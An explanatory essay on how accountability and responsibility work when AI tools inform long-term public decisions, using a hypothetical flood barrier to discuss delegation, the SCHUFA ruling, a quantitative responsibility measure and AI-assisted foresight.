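# Accountability for long-term decisions: can AI inform judgment while people stay responsible?

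## What is accountability, and why is it harder for long-term decisions?

Accountability is a relation in which a person or organisation must explain and justify a decision to a body that can question them, judge what they did and impose consequences. A minister is accountable to parliament, a company board to its shareholders, and a surgeon to a disciplinary tribunal. This works much better for decisions whose results show quickly than for long-term decisions, meaning those that are hard to reverse and whose main consequences arrive after the people who made them have left their posts. Examples include choosing a site for nuclear waste and building a sea wall. Governments and companies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast and compare those distant consequences, so much of the reasoning behind a choice may come from a system that cannot be held accountable.

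Suppose the environment minister of a coastal country must decide whether to build a flood barrier across the estuary below a port city. The barrier should protect the city for 100 years. An AI system projects how far the sea will rise, how often storms will coincide with high tides, how many people will live behind the barrier in 2100, and what each option will cost. The minister cannot check these figures herself, and she will probably be out of office before the barrier is first used.

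The "AI system" in such a ministry is likely to be several tools joined together. Simulations use physical or economic rules to work out how water or a city would behave under stated conditions, and machine learning can speed them up or replace parts of them. Forecasting systems learn patterns from past records and use them to estimate probabilities. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, process and produce text, so an official can use one to condense thousands of pages of results into a briefing for the minister. Accountability problems can arise with any of these tools. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) do not limit the subject to opaque "black-box" models or fully automated decisions. They point out that a risk score that only informs a criminal court may deserve more attention than the fully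 automatic translation of company news.

### Who answers to whom

People often use "accountability" loosely to praise officials who seem open, fair or efficient. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions, and he proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can check. In his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

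In the barrier case, the minister is the actor and a parliamentary committee is one possible forum. Her account covers why she chose a barrier, why she chose that height and what she made of the projections. The committee can ask why she trusted the storm figures, and it can publish a damning report. The consequences might be a call for her resignation, a blocked budget or bad press. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not come from the forum itself. Auditors, for example, usually expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. The minister will also face several forums at once, with different concerns. A court will ask whether she acted lawfully, and the audit office will ask whether she spent the money well.

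Under the narrow definition, transparency and participation don't amount to accountability, even together, though ministries often offer them in its place. Publishing every projection online is transparency. It gives a forum material to work with, but no particular body has to read it and respond. Consulting the residents of the estuary is participation. They can give their views before the decision, but they get no power to judge the minister afterwards.

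### Four senses of "responsible"

Responsibility differs from accountability. The person or body responsible for a decision is the one to whom it properly belongs, with the duties, praise or blame that follow. The word covers several relations, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished in the twentieth century and writers on AI have since adapted. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and machines, borrows a version that amounts to four questions: what made this happen, who must answer for it morally, who is liable in law, and whose duty was it to do something?

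Suppose that in 2075 a storm surge tops the barrier and floods the city.

- **Causal responsibility** belongs to everything that helped bring the flood about: the storm, a worn hinge, the minister's choice of height, the AI system's low estimate of sea level.
- **Role responsibility** comes with a post. The minister had a duty to decide with care, the modelling team to report its uncertainty, the maintenance manager to inspect the hinge.
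- **Legal responsibility** settles who must pay compensation, obey a court order or suffer punishment.
- **Moral responsibility** concerns who deserves blame or praise.

These can easily occur separately. The storm, for example, was a cause but was not at fault. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) also divides moral responsibility into being the author of an outcome and being liable to moral sanction for it. The minister is plainly an author of the barrier's height, but whether anyone should blame her depends on what she had reason to believe.

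The sources disagree slightly about whether legal liability requires causation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as a necessary condition, while *What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, allows that one party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the employee still caused the harm. It still matters for the barrier, because the body that pays in 2075 may have done nothing wrong.

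In this scheme, the AI system can have a task, such as projecting sea level, and its estimate can be a cause of the flood. But according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, it cannot have moral or legal duties, because it is not a legal person and, in that paper's framework, not a moral agent. So "the AI got it wrong" may correctly describe a cause of the flood, but it doesn't identify who should have noticed the error.

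### What a century does to accountability

By 2075 the minister, who is the actor here, will be dead, so nobody will be able to question her or impose consequences on her. The forum will very likely still exist, since parliaments, courts and audit offices tend to outlive their members. Bovens describes a milder form of this problem in ordinary committees, whose members often move on before anyone can see that their rules worked badly. He calls what they leave behind "orphaned decisions". The minister's future absence also weakens accountability in the present. Accountability looks backwards, but much of its value lies in anticipation, because officials who expect hard questions adjust their policies beforehand. A minister who knows that the questions will come after her death has little besides her conscience and her reputation to keep her careful.

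Parliament could hold the ministry to account instead, since the ministry will still exist. Courts and auditors often do this, which spares them from having to identify the individuals responsible. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts this approach but objects to relying on it alone, because the people inside the organisation still bear many of the consequences and still have to respond. In 2075 those people would be officials who were children, or not yet born, when the minister signed. Taxpayers would fund the compensation, including some whose own homes had flooded.

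In politics, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and each answers to whoever delegated to them. Most of the people who will live behind the barrier are not part of this chain. Toby Ord, in the foreword to Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), remarks that most of the people who stand to win or lose from climate change do not yet exist. They cannot vote, sue, write to a newspaper or attend a hearing. Today's voters pay for the barrier and may never need it. The introduction to *The Long View* lists election incentives among the causes of political short-sightedness, along with uncertainty, bias and time inconsistency (roughly, endorsing a patient plan and then abandoning it when it is time to pay for it). Reformers have proposed institutions to speak for future generations, and economists dispute how heavily to discount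 future benefits. Under ordinary arrangements, though, the residents of 2100 cannot hold the minister to account for neglecting them.

Many people will also have contributed to the barrier by 2075. When many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, and argued for tracing what each person caused and chose.

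The list for the barrier includes the modellers who picked the data, the firm that sold the AI system, the civil servant who cut the briefing to four pages, the treasury official who reduced the height, the contractor, decades of maintenance managers, and later ministers who each put off raising the gates. AI makes the list longer. Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer who relies on software to rate job applicants because her managers push it, her training was poor and she has no time to do otherwise. She made the decisions, but she is not the only person responsible for them. An overworked analyst in the flood ministry could easily be in the same position.

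Thompson thinks finding the individuals responsible is less hopeless than it seems, provided investigators describe the failure narrowly enough. Perhaps no single person caused the environmental harm of an oil spill, but investigators may be able to name the people who skipped the usual precautions at the well. He is also reluctant to accept ignorance as an excuse. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen a particular crew's lapse, because some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should guard against them. He concedes that a great disaster can do more harm than individuals can fairly be blamed for. To deal with that remaining harm, he proposes appointing named overseers in advance to watch the organisation for structural defects and press for repairs, so that people will know whom to blame if the overseers neglect this work.

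In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, a reply to Thompson's original paper, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that the conclusion that responsibility goes missing "in principle" is too quick and arises mainly from faulty method. They may be right about the philosophy, but with a barrier the practical obstacle looks worse than the theoretical one. Even a perfect account of who contributed what needs records and witnesses, and after fifty years the ministry may have few of either. Investigators can also choose not to assign individual blame, as the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Thompson argues that this weakened its proposals for reform, because readers could learn that agencies had failed to share information, but not which officials had failed to share it, and so not which offices needed redesign.

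Finally, luck makes it hard to judge a decision by its outcome. Suppose the minister builds a flood barrier with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being overtopped in any given year. If that chance stays constant and the years are independent, the probability of at least one overtopping in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Among ten cities with such barriers, we should expect about one to suffer a disaster in that time, even if nobody made a mistake. If the minister instead ignores her engineers and builds a cheap barrier with a 1 in 100 annual chance of being overtopped, the probability rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That still leaves a 37% chance that no flood overtops the barrier all century and her decision looks wise.

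The early years say even less. Over the first decade the good barrier has a 99% chance of staying dry and the bad one has a 90% chance, so a quiet decade, which may be all that the minister's critics have to go on, hardly distinguishes the two. (Rising seas make matters worse, since the yearly chance then changes over time and becomes one more disputed projection.)

### Judging the decision or the result

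If results are this noisy and this late, a forum has to judge the minister on what she could have known when she signed. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on senior transport officials, calls the habit of judging a decision by its result "outcome bias". Poker players call it "resulting" and train themselves out of it, because the right play loses many hands and wins only over a long run. The city builds only one barrier, so it has no long run of results by which to judge the decision.

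Under Thompson's standard of the competent official, a minister is accountable for what she could have known, not just what she knew. If she never asked how the AI system had performed on past storms, she cannot excuse herself by saying that nobody told her.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) defines process accountability as answering for how one did a task, with little regard to the result, and outcome accountability as answering for the result, with little regard to the method. Most real systems mix the two. Defenders of process accountability say it is unfair and wasteful to punish people for what they cannot control. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that pressure for results makes people find ways to control what seemed uncontrollable, and that following a process becomes an empty ritual, with officials citing best practice to excuse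 every failure.

Experiments give mixed support for process accountability. Many of the laboratory studies that Patil and colleagues review favour it. In these studies, people who must explain their method give better-calibrated probabilities and put less additional money into failing projects. But Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference. When they divided the tasks by difficulty, process accountability did better on the simple ones and outcome accountability on the complex ones. The evidence is thin, with only three experiments on simple tasks and six on complex ones, and the results vary enormously. Taken at face value, though, it counts against using process accountability for highly complex tasks such as planning a flood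 barrier.

Long-term decisions still need process accountability because people can be held to account for outcomes only once those outcomes are known. The researchers in those nine experiments could measure how well people had done, but nobody can judge the minister by the flood of 2075 while she can still answer for it. Parts of her decision do produce early results, such as construction costs, gate tests and the accuracy of the projections for the first few years, and a forum can reasonably hold her and her officials to account for those. But it can examine only the quality of her reasoning when it asks whether the barrier was the right choice for the century. The National Academies suggest checking whether the decision fitted the facts and the values of those on whose behalf she took it, whether it was workable, and whether it left room to change course as knowledge improved.

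Accountability can still become a ritual, including when officials use AI. Patil and colleagues note that laboratory participants usually did not know which procedures their evaluators would approve, which probably made them think harder. Officials in real organisations generally do know, and can simply conform. If the approved procedure is to run an AI system, a minister can run it, attach the output, sign, and have a complete answer for anyone who asks only whether she followed the rules. A committee that wants to know more has to ask questions she can answer only if she did some thinking herself: which projection she doubted, which option she turned down and why, and what evidence would have changed her mind.

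## When does AI advice become an AI decision?

Suppose two ministers receive the same briefing, in which an AI system has compared four designs for the flood barrier and ranked the 6-metre design first. They sign identical orders to build it. Before signing, the first minister asked her officials to rerun the comparison with a faster rise in sea level, and asked why nobody had costed moving the port. After hearing the answers, she still thought 6 metres was best. The second minister read the ranking in the car and signed.

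The signature shows who had formal authority, which is the right to settle a matter under the law or an organisation's rules, but it is little guide to effective authority, which is whatever determined the outcome. The system gave the first minister more possibilities to consider, and she chose among them. The second minister handed the choice to the system, though nobody ordered her to and she may sincerely believe that she decided. Most real cases fall between these two, and placing them requires knowing which parts of the work the system did and what the person could still have changed.

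### The parts of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing whether and how far to automate each of four functions in a system: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. In the barrier case, tide gauges and satellites acquire the information and a model turns it into projections. A person or a system then selects a design. Many years later, software may carry out a further decision by closing the gates when a storm approaches.

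Selection, the third function, is the only one that looks like deciding, but it depends on the functions before it. An official who keeps it may therefore control less of the decision than she seems to. Suppose the ministry's rule is to build the cheapest barrier that keeps the yearly chance of flooding below 1 in 1,000. Once the model has supplied the costs and the chances, applying the rule is arithmetic, and a minister who has no other information about storms can do little except confirm the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask what responsibility a person has when everything she knows about an event comes from the system. They conclude that people often contribute little to outcomes even when the design assigns them major functions.

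Automating the last function can matter much less. If the gates close automatically whenever the forecast tide passes a certain level, and a minister chose that level after proper discussion, the software is carrying out her decision. Counting the automated functions is therefore a poor way to tell who decided.

Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An engineer who used to read tide records line by line might have noticed a faulty gauge. If she now reads a summary that averages the fault away, she still has the job of reviewing the data but is less able to do it.

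Loi and Spielkamp offer another way to divide delegation to machines, based on the kind of reason that should guide the work. In cognitive delegation, a person hands over inferences, which should be guided by evidence, while in executive delegation she hands over choices or tasks, which should be guided by practical reasons. For example, "The sea will probably rise 80 centimetres by 2100" is an inference, while "Build to 6 metres" is a choice that depends on both the sea level and how much safety is worth paying for.

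Neither kind has to reduce her responsibility. Loi and Spielkamp describe an ideal case in which the person remains fully responsible for what the system does on her behalf. She sets the overall goal, everything the system does serves that goal as she intended, and she understands how relying on the system may alter her beliefs and even her values. The last condition is hard to meet, because a minister who has spent ten years reading briefings that express every loss in money may come to think of losses that way without noticing.

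Real delegation falls short of the ideal in several ways. The overworked personnel officer in the paper shared responsibility with the managers who pushed the software on her. In other cases, somebody else has built a different goal into the tool, and the user accepts it because doing without the tool would mean giving up too much. The paper gives the example of a woman who uses a social network because all her friends do, although its designers want her to look at the screen for as long as possible. A ministry could be in the same position if the only good flood model available came from a firm that built it for insurers, to minimise insured losses. The results would then give no weight to the losses of uninsured tenants.

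Users may also not understand what a system does. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a man who signs up for an experiment on a dating app without understanding what he has agreed to. The app gives him the worst match its algorithm can find, and he meets the right partner for the first time in his life. Although the match turned out well, he had no meaningful control over it, because he would have declined it had he known where it came from. Similarly, if a barrier held for a century, that would not show that the minister had decided anything.

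### Deliberate delegation and drift

A more recent paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, which transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work. The parties also need clear roles and limits, a clear statement of intent and some basis for trusting each other. Either party may be a person or an AI system.

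The definition fits a minister who delegates to a civil servant, since she can question and discipline him. It fits an AI system less well. A system can be given effective authority, meaning that its output settles what happens, but no forum can hold it to account in Bovens's sense. The person who delegates to the system therefore has to stay accountable for the result, because otherwise nobody would be.

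The framework is more useful for choosing what to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues list characteristics of tasks that need caution, including results that are hard to verify, effects that are hard to undo, and success that depends more on preference than fact. Choosing the height of the barrier has all three. Nobody can check a projection for 2100 until 2100, nobody can cheaply rebuild the barrier, and people reasonably disagree about how much today's taxpayers owe to residents who aren't born yet. For tasks like this, the framework calls for expensive oversight or a highly trusted delegate, tighter lines of authority, and a person to specify the values. Summarising 3,000 planning objections is different, because an official can compare a sample with the originals and run the job again. The ministry could sensibly delegate the summaries but choose the height itself.

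However, this kind of delegation is deliberate, and the second minister never chose to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues come closer to her case when they borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They worry about chains of AI agents in which each one passes on a slightly wrong instruction because it breaks no explicit rule, and they want designers to build in enough friction for an agent to stop and query an ambiguous request. Officials can have a zone of indifference towards software too. If the rankings look normal for three years, they may approve the fourth year's ranking without reading it, and authority will have shifted to the software without anyone deciding that it should.

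### Five tests

Since authority can drift in this way, a committee or auditor needs signs that it can look for afterwards.

Whether AI advice becomes an AI decision depends partly on who framed the question. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) write from operational research, which applies mathematics to planning and logistics. Their paper, *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, describes three components of a decision-making system. A "moderator" turns an unsatisfactory situation into a definite question and keeps the process moving, a "generator" builds possible solutions, and a "decider" picks one. In the paper's running example, a delivery firm's complaint that its drivers' rounds aren't working becomes the question of how to serve every client in a day. In the barrier case, "the port city floods" could become "how high should the barrier be?" or "where should the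 city grow?", and whoever chooses the question about height has ruled out most of the possible answers before any ranking begins.

People who work without automation often change the question when none of the solutions looks acceptable. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that automation makes this harder. Analysts fix the form of the data and the search method in advance, because revisiting these choices for every run would use up the time the tool was supposed to save.

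Another test is how the options and criteria are chosen. Analysts who plan delivery rounds usually minimise distance or time, and they rarely consider where the driver would like to have lunch. Bellenguez and colleagues blame this partly on professional habit, since a specialist in one kind of mathematical problem tends to see that problem everywhere. A powerful algorithm makes the omission more serious. Someone who plans a round by hand won't find the shortest route, which leaves the driver some room to adapt. The algorithm finds a much shorter route and removes that slack, which nobody had counted as valuable. Similarly, if the flood model minimises cost per household protected and nobody has entered the salt marsh as a benefit, the marsh may disappear from all four designs. The minister would then have no say about the marsh, even with a free choice among the designs.

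Bellenguez and colleagues see a drawback in the obvious remedy of letting users change the criteria. A transport manager can use that freedom to ignore the measures of fatigue that careful analysts included, so more discretion for users is not always better for the people affected. Whoever must answer for the decision should at least know the criteria and have had a real chance to challenge them.

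It also matters whether the person deciding can justify the decision without citing the system. In Loi and Spielkamp's example, a personnel officer could truthfully say that the software seemed the fairest and most accurate way to rank applicants in the time she had. But the software was unsuitable for that post, and she didn't know this because she had been poorly trained. Loi and Spielkamp argue that no reasonable person should accept her answer, however sincere.

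Almost everyone would fail this test if it were applied strictly, because ministers have always relied on hydrologists whose work they cannot check. A fairer version would treat inferences and choices differently. The minister may cite the system for a premise, such as the expected rise in sea level, if she can also explain why it deserves trust on that point. She needs her own reasons for the conclusion, such as why a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding is acceptable and why today's residents should pay for the protection. If her only reason for choosing 6 metres is that the system ranked it first, she has delegated the choice.

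People must also be able to reject the advice in practice. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors treated the software as an assistant that flagged possible diagnoses, and they expected to evaluate and sometimes override it as part of their job. In the banks, the software approved or refused loans and the staff explained the results to customers. Some bankers described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but the bankers had little means of entering those facts or changing the outcome. They were accountable to customers for decisions they had no authority over, which Lee and colleagues call "accountability-authority asymmetry".

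The doctors and a recruiting director in the management group all received recommendations they could formally refuse. But the director's colleagues treated the recommendation as the default. He could follow it without comment, whereas "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Someone who looked only at the software's design could easily classify both systems as decision support and miss the difference in who had to explain themselves.

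Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is. The software also played each role in only one line of work, so the study cannot separate the effect of that role from the effect of, say, medical training. Still, the mechanism is plausible and easy to look for in a ministry. An auditor can ask whether a minister has to write a justification for rejecting the ranking but not for accepting it, and whether she has the staff and time to commission another analysis. She will also know that if she overrules the system and the city floods, people will blame her for overruling it.

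The remaining test is how often people reject the advice, which is the easiest to measure but probably also the easiest to misinterpret. A European court and two engineers have each relied on a similar test.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether producing a score can count as a decision when a different organisation acts on it. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights,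 citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The firm that sold the ministry its flood model could similarly say that it only supplied information and that the ministry made the decision.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that have legal effects on them, or affect them in a similarly significant way, if those decisions are "based solely on automated processing".

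If the bank's refusal were the only decision, Article 22 might not apply, because a bank employee could have been involved. The Court looked at the score instead, and held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about someone's ability to pay. It treated it as undisputed that this calculation was automated. For the effect on the applicant, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. On this reasoning, an employee's approval at the bank doesn't change the result, because the automated decision was made before the file arrived.

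The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it. The bank might have to explain it to the applicant but usually couldn't, because it didn't have the information. The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court left the dispute to the national court, as it does in all preliminary rulings.

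Article 22 protects individuals against decisions made from their personal data, so it does not cover a sea-level projection. The Court's reasoning is still useful for the barrier. The judges gave little weight to SCHUFA's description of its own role and asked what usually happened once a lender received the score.

Nathan Genicot pointed out an awkward consequence of this a week later in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The same score could be a decision when one bank applies a strict cut-off and mere information when another weighs it against other evidence. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, and at that stage it may not know how each buyer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers use credit scores too. Genicot suggests, as one solution, treating every agency's score as a decision. He mentions an American law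 that requires agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer uses them. This approach would be easier to administer, but it would put a score that a lender barely considered in the same category as one that determined the outcome.

### Measuring a person's share

The Court did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. Douer and Meyer's measure could quantify that reliance. The person's share is the fraction of an observer's uncertainty about what she will do that remains once the observer knows what the system advised. It is 0 if the advice always predicts her action and 1 if the advice doesn't help predict it at all.

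The unit of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from information theory. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has only about 0.29 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. For a person who chooses an action X after receiving advice Y, Douer and Meyer define her share as

share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

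Here H(X) is the uncertainty about her action before the observer knows the advice, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the advice, and H(X,Y) is the joint uncertainty about the advice and the action.

Suppose the flood ministry also handles hundreds of small schemes each year. The system recommends "build" for half of them and "reject" for the other half, and an official follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. She therefore also builds half of the schemes, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once an observer knows the advice, the remaining uncertainty is

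H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 ≈ 0.29

Her share is 0.29 divided by 1, or about 0.29. If she follows only 70% of the advice, the same calculation gives about 0.88.

| Advice followed | Official's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 0% | 0 |

An official's share rises quickly at first as she overrules more of the advice, because an observer who knows only the advice cannot tell which recommendations she will overrule. If she overrules 5% of the advice, her share is 29%, so the share is not the percentage of outcomes she changed.

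Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system in which software and an operator both try to tell targets from non-targets. In their main example, the operator's share falls below 20% when the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling them apart, and it is close to zero when the software is more than three times as good. It makes no difference whether she has to approve each attack or may only veto it, because she has the same information in both cases. (Their model ignores time pressure, which would probably matter a great deal in practice.)

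This result can change when the operator and the software have different values. In one comparison, where the software was three times as good as the operator, her share was under 10% when they weighed mistakes similarly, but between 40% and 50% when they weighed them very differently. A minister who fears a rare catastrophic flood far more than a model's designers did may likewise have good reason to reject the model's recommendation, even if it forecasts better than she does.

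But the measure has serious faults as a test of whether somebody really decided. It rewards arbitrary dissent, since an official who ignores the advice and tosses a coin gets a perfect 1. An official who always does the opposite of what the system recommends gets 0, because her behaviour is as predictable as if she always followed it.

A high share can also go with poor results. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students judge whether items from an imaginary factory were defective, using the length of a rectangle and a red or green signal from a classification system. Some students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart. When they worked with an accurate system, their average share was 46%, although the best strategy would have given them 12%. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following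 the signal. (That paper misprints the second form of the formula, subtracting H(X) where the original correctly has H(Y).)

Informed agreement has the opposite effect. Someone who investigates every scheme for a week and agrees with the system each time gets 0, the same as someone who never opens the file. The formula detects association, which can exist without influence. Suppose an official decides before she sees the advice and matches it 95% of the time because she and the system are both good at the job. Her share is still 0.29, although the advice didn't affect her decisions. A ministry could tell these cases apart by having officials record a provisional view before they see the recommendation.

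The measure also leaves out who framed the question. An official who wrote the system's criteria and then follows its advice every time has a share of 0, even though the results carry out her own policy. An official who overrules 30% of the advice has a share of 0.88, even if a software firm chose all the options and she has never questioned them. Douer and Meyer present it as a measure of causal responsibility only, so it cannot show whether anyone deserves blame.

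The calculation also needs many similar cases and fairly stable behaviour, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. The ministry's small schemes might provide these. If auditors found that an official's share had been close to zero over 300 schemes, they would have grounds to review some of the files and ask what her reasons were and what consequences she would have faced for disagreeing. The minister decides on only one barrier, so the auditors could not do this calculation for her. They would have to rely on the other tests and on any record of the questions she asked before she signed.

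## What can AI add to deliberation about distant consequences, and how reliable is it?

The minister who asked why nobody had costed moving the port was widening the decision before she made it. AI tools can do some of this work by proposing options, tracing knock-on effects, pointing out people the ministry has overlooked, and extending the analysis further into the future. How accurate they need to be depends on whether she uses them for prediction or foresight.

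A prediction is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, such as "there is a 60% chance that the sea will rise by more than 70 centimetres by 2100". Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures, including unlikely ones. For example, an official might ask what the ministry would regret if the port closed in 2060 and half the city moved away. Even if nobody expects the port to close, the answer may expose a weakness in the plan. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns that predictions tend to present the future as fixed, and she wants policymakers to use AI mainly to explore what they could still change.

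Officials can move from foresight to prediction without noticing. Once the minister spends money because the port might close, she is relying on an estimate of how likely a closure is, even if nobody has written it down.

### More options and more consequences

RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small pilot in which researchers used a language model to draft a strategy for reducing violent crime. Their prompt described several "virtual stakeholders" with different concerns. The model assessed the draft from each stakeholder's point of view, suggested changes, kept those that improved the overall fit with the requirements, and repeated the process. The procedure imitates search methods from operational research that reach a good solution through many small improvements.

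The researchers found the resulting draft much more detailed, and closer to the evidence, than what the model produced when they simply asked for a strategy. That is a weak baseline, and they didn't compare the draft with what a few experienced officials could have written. They consider such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion. A search that accepts only improvements can also get stuck near its starting point. If the first draft is about the height of a barrier, feedback from the virtual residents will probably lead to a better barrier, and an official who wants to consider moving the port may have to add that option herself.

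Tracing knock-on effects usually takes a simulation. Pérez-Ortiz dates computer models of the whole world to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which examined what exponential growth would do in a world of finite resources. Governments have used climate simulations for decades, and used epidemic models to set health policy during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Much of what machine learning adds is speed. Suppose a detailed simulation of the estuary needs a day to work through one storm. Engineers can run it for a few hundred storms, train a model to reproduce the results, and then use this fast copy to estimate the effects of many thousands more. The minister can change an assumption during a meeting and see the answer before it ends. But the copy is trustworthy only for storms like those in its training data, and the worst storms of 2090 may not be. Both versions also trace only the links that modellers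 put in. If nothing connects the barrier to rents, no number of runs will show that safer streets price out the tenants. (Modellers' choices about what to count as a loss are value judgements too.)

A decision theatre is a room with large screens where officials, experts and residents can explore such simulations together. Arizona State University pioneered the idea. In *The Future is Coded*, Esposito and De Cremer (2025) imagine a city debating how to adapt to climate change. Someone asks what would happen with more green space in one district, and a new map appears within seconds. They expect people who watch a bad future unfold together to agree more easily on preventing it. This is plausible, but they don't report any decision that a decision theatre improved, and a vivid map could just as easily give a group more confidence than the model deserves. Their most useful proposal for accountability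 is a record of which scenarios the system generated and on what basis. With that record, a parliamentary committee in 2040 could see whether anyone had simulated moving the port, and who dropped the option.

AI has clearer results in gathering and summarising evidence, at least over short periods. Pérez-Ortiz reports that the Australian state of Victoria set up a programme to monitor symptoms and patient characteristics across its hospitals, and that officials identified and dealt with six public health problems within four months. A ministry could also use a language model to summarise 400 studies of storm surges. As with the planning objections, an official would need to spot-check the result, because the model may leave out an awkward study or invent one.

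### More people and longer horizons

In Uganda, the United Nations Global Pulse initiative used software to analyse what people said on the radio. According to Pérez-Ortiz, the concerns it picked up informed the planning and order of development projects. People who speak on the radio are not a representative sample of the country, but they are real people who can complain if officials misunderstand them.

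Nobody can record the residents of 2100, so attempts to consider them start from projections. For a London exhibition called "Future of Nature", the conservation charity WWF used AI to project how the UK's environment might look under different degrees of human intervention. An AI narrator described these futures from nature's point of view. Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, report that policymakers and activists could use the results to debate the consequences, but don't mention any policy that changed as a result.

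In 2021 the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future questioned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released before ChatGPT, as part of its hearings for a statement on the European Union's strategic foresight. According to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021), the committee's experts set up two "personalities" for the hearing, Muskie and Saara. Media Evolution's *Facilitating Decision-making and Governance* lists the causes of poverty, unemployment and education among the topics. The chairman called the hearing "one of the most interesting meetings ever" and promised more experiments.

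The hearing is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems of 2026. But the Committee for the Future kept unusually good records. Its report *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022) prints the written exchanges from the meeting word for word, along with the conversations the experts used to prepare the two characters, so a reader can check how far the preparation shaped the answers. That matters because Muskie and Saara were the same model set up in two ways, and neither character had any views before the experts wrote its part.

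### Why a simulated voice is not representation

Scheuermann and Aristidou would go further and use AI to give future people a regular voice in decisions. They separate the right to voice, meaning a chance to put forward information and arguments, from the right to decide. Combining the two gives four possible roles:

| | No right to decide | Right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **No right to voice** | Facilitator: reserves time on the agenda for absent groups | Optimizer: allocates conservation money by fixed criteria |
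| **Right to voice** | Consultant: models the damage from a new suburb and advises | Collaborator: argues for wildlife on a conservation board and votes |

They see promise in all four roles but warn that the two that include a right to decide raise serious ethical and legal questions. To make the system trustworthy, they recommend involving affected groups and experts in its design, disclosing where its data came from, and teaching users how it works.

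These precautions could make a simulated voice better informed, but not a representative. A member of parliament represents her voters because they chose her and can correct her. The residents of 2100 cannot authorise anyone to speak for them now, or object when a system misrepresents them.

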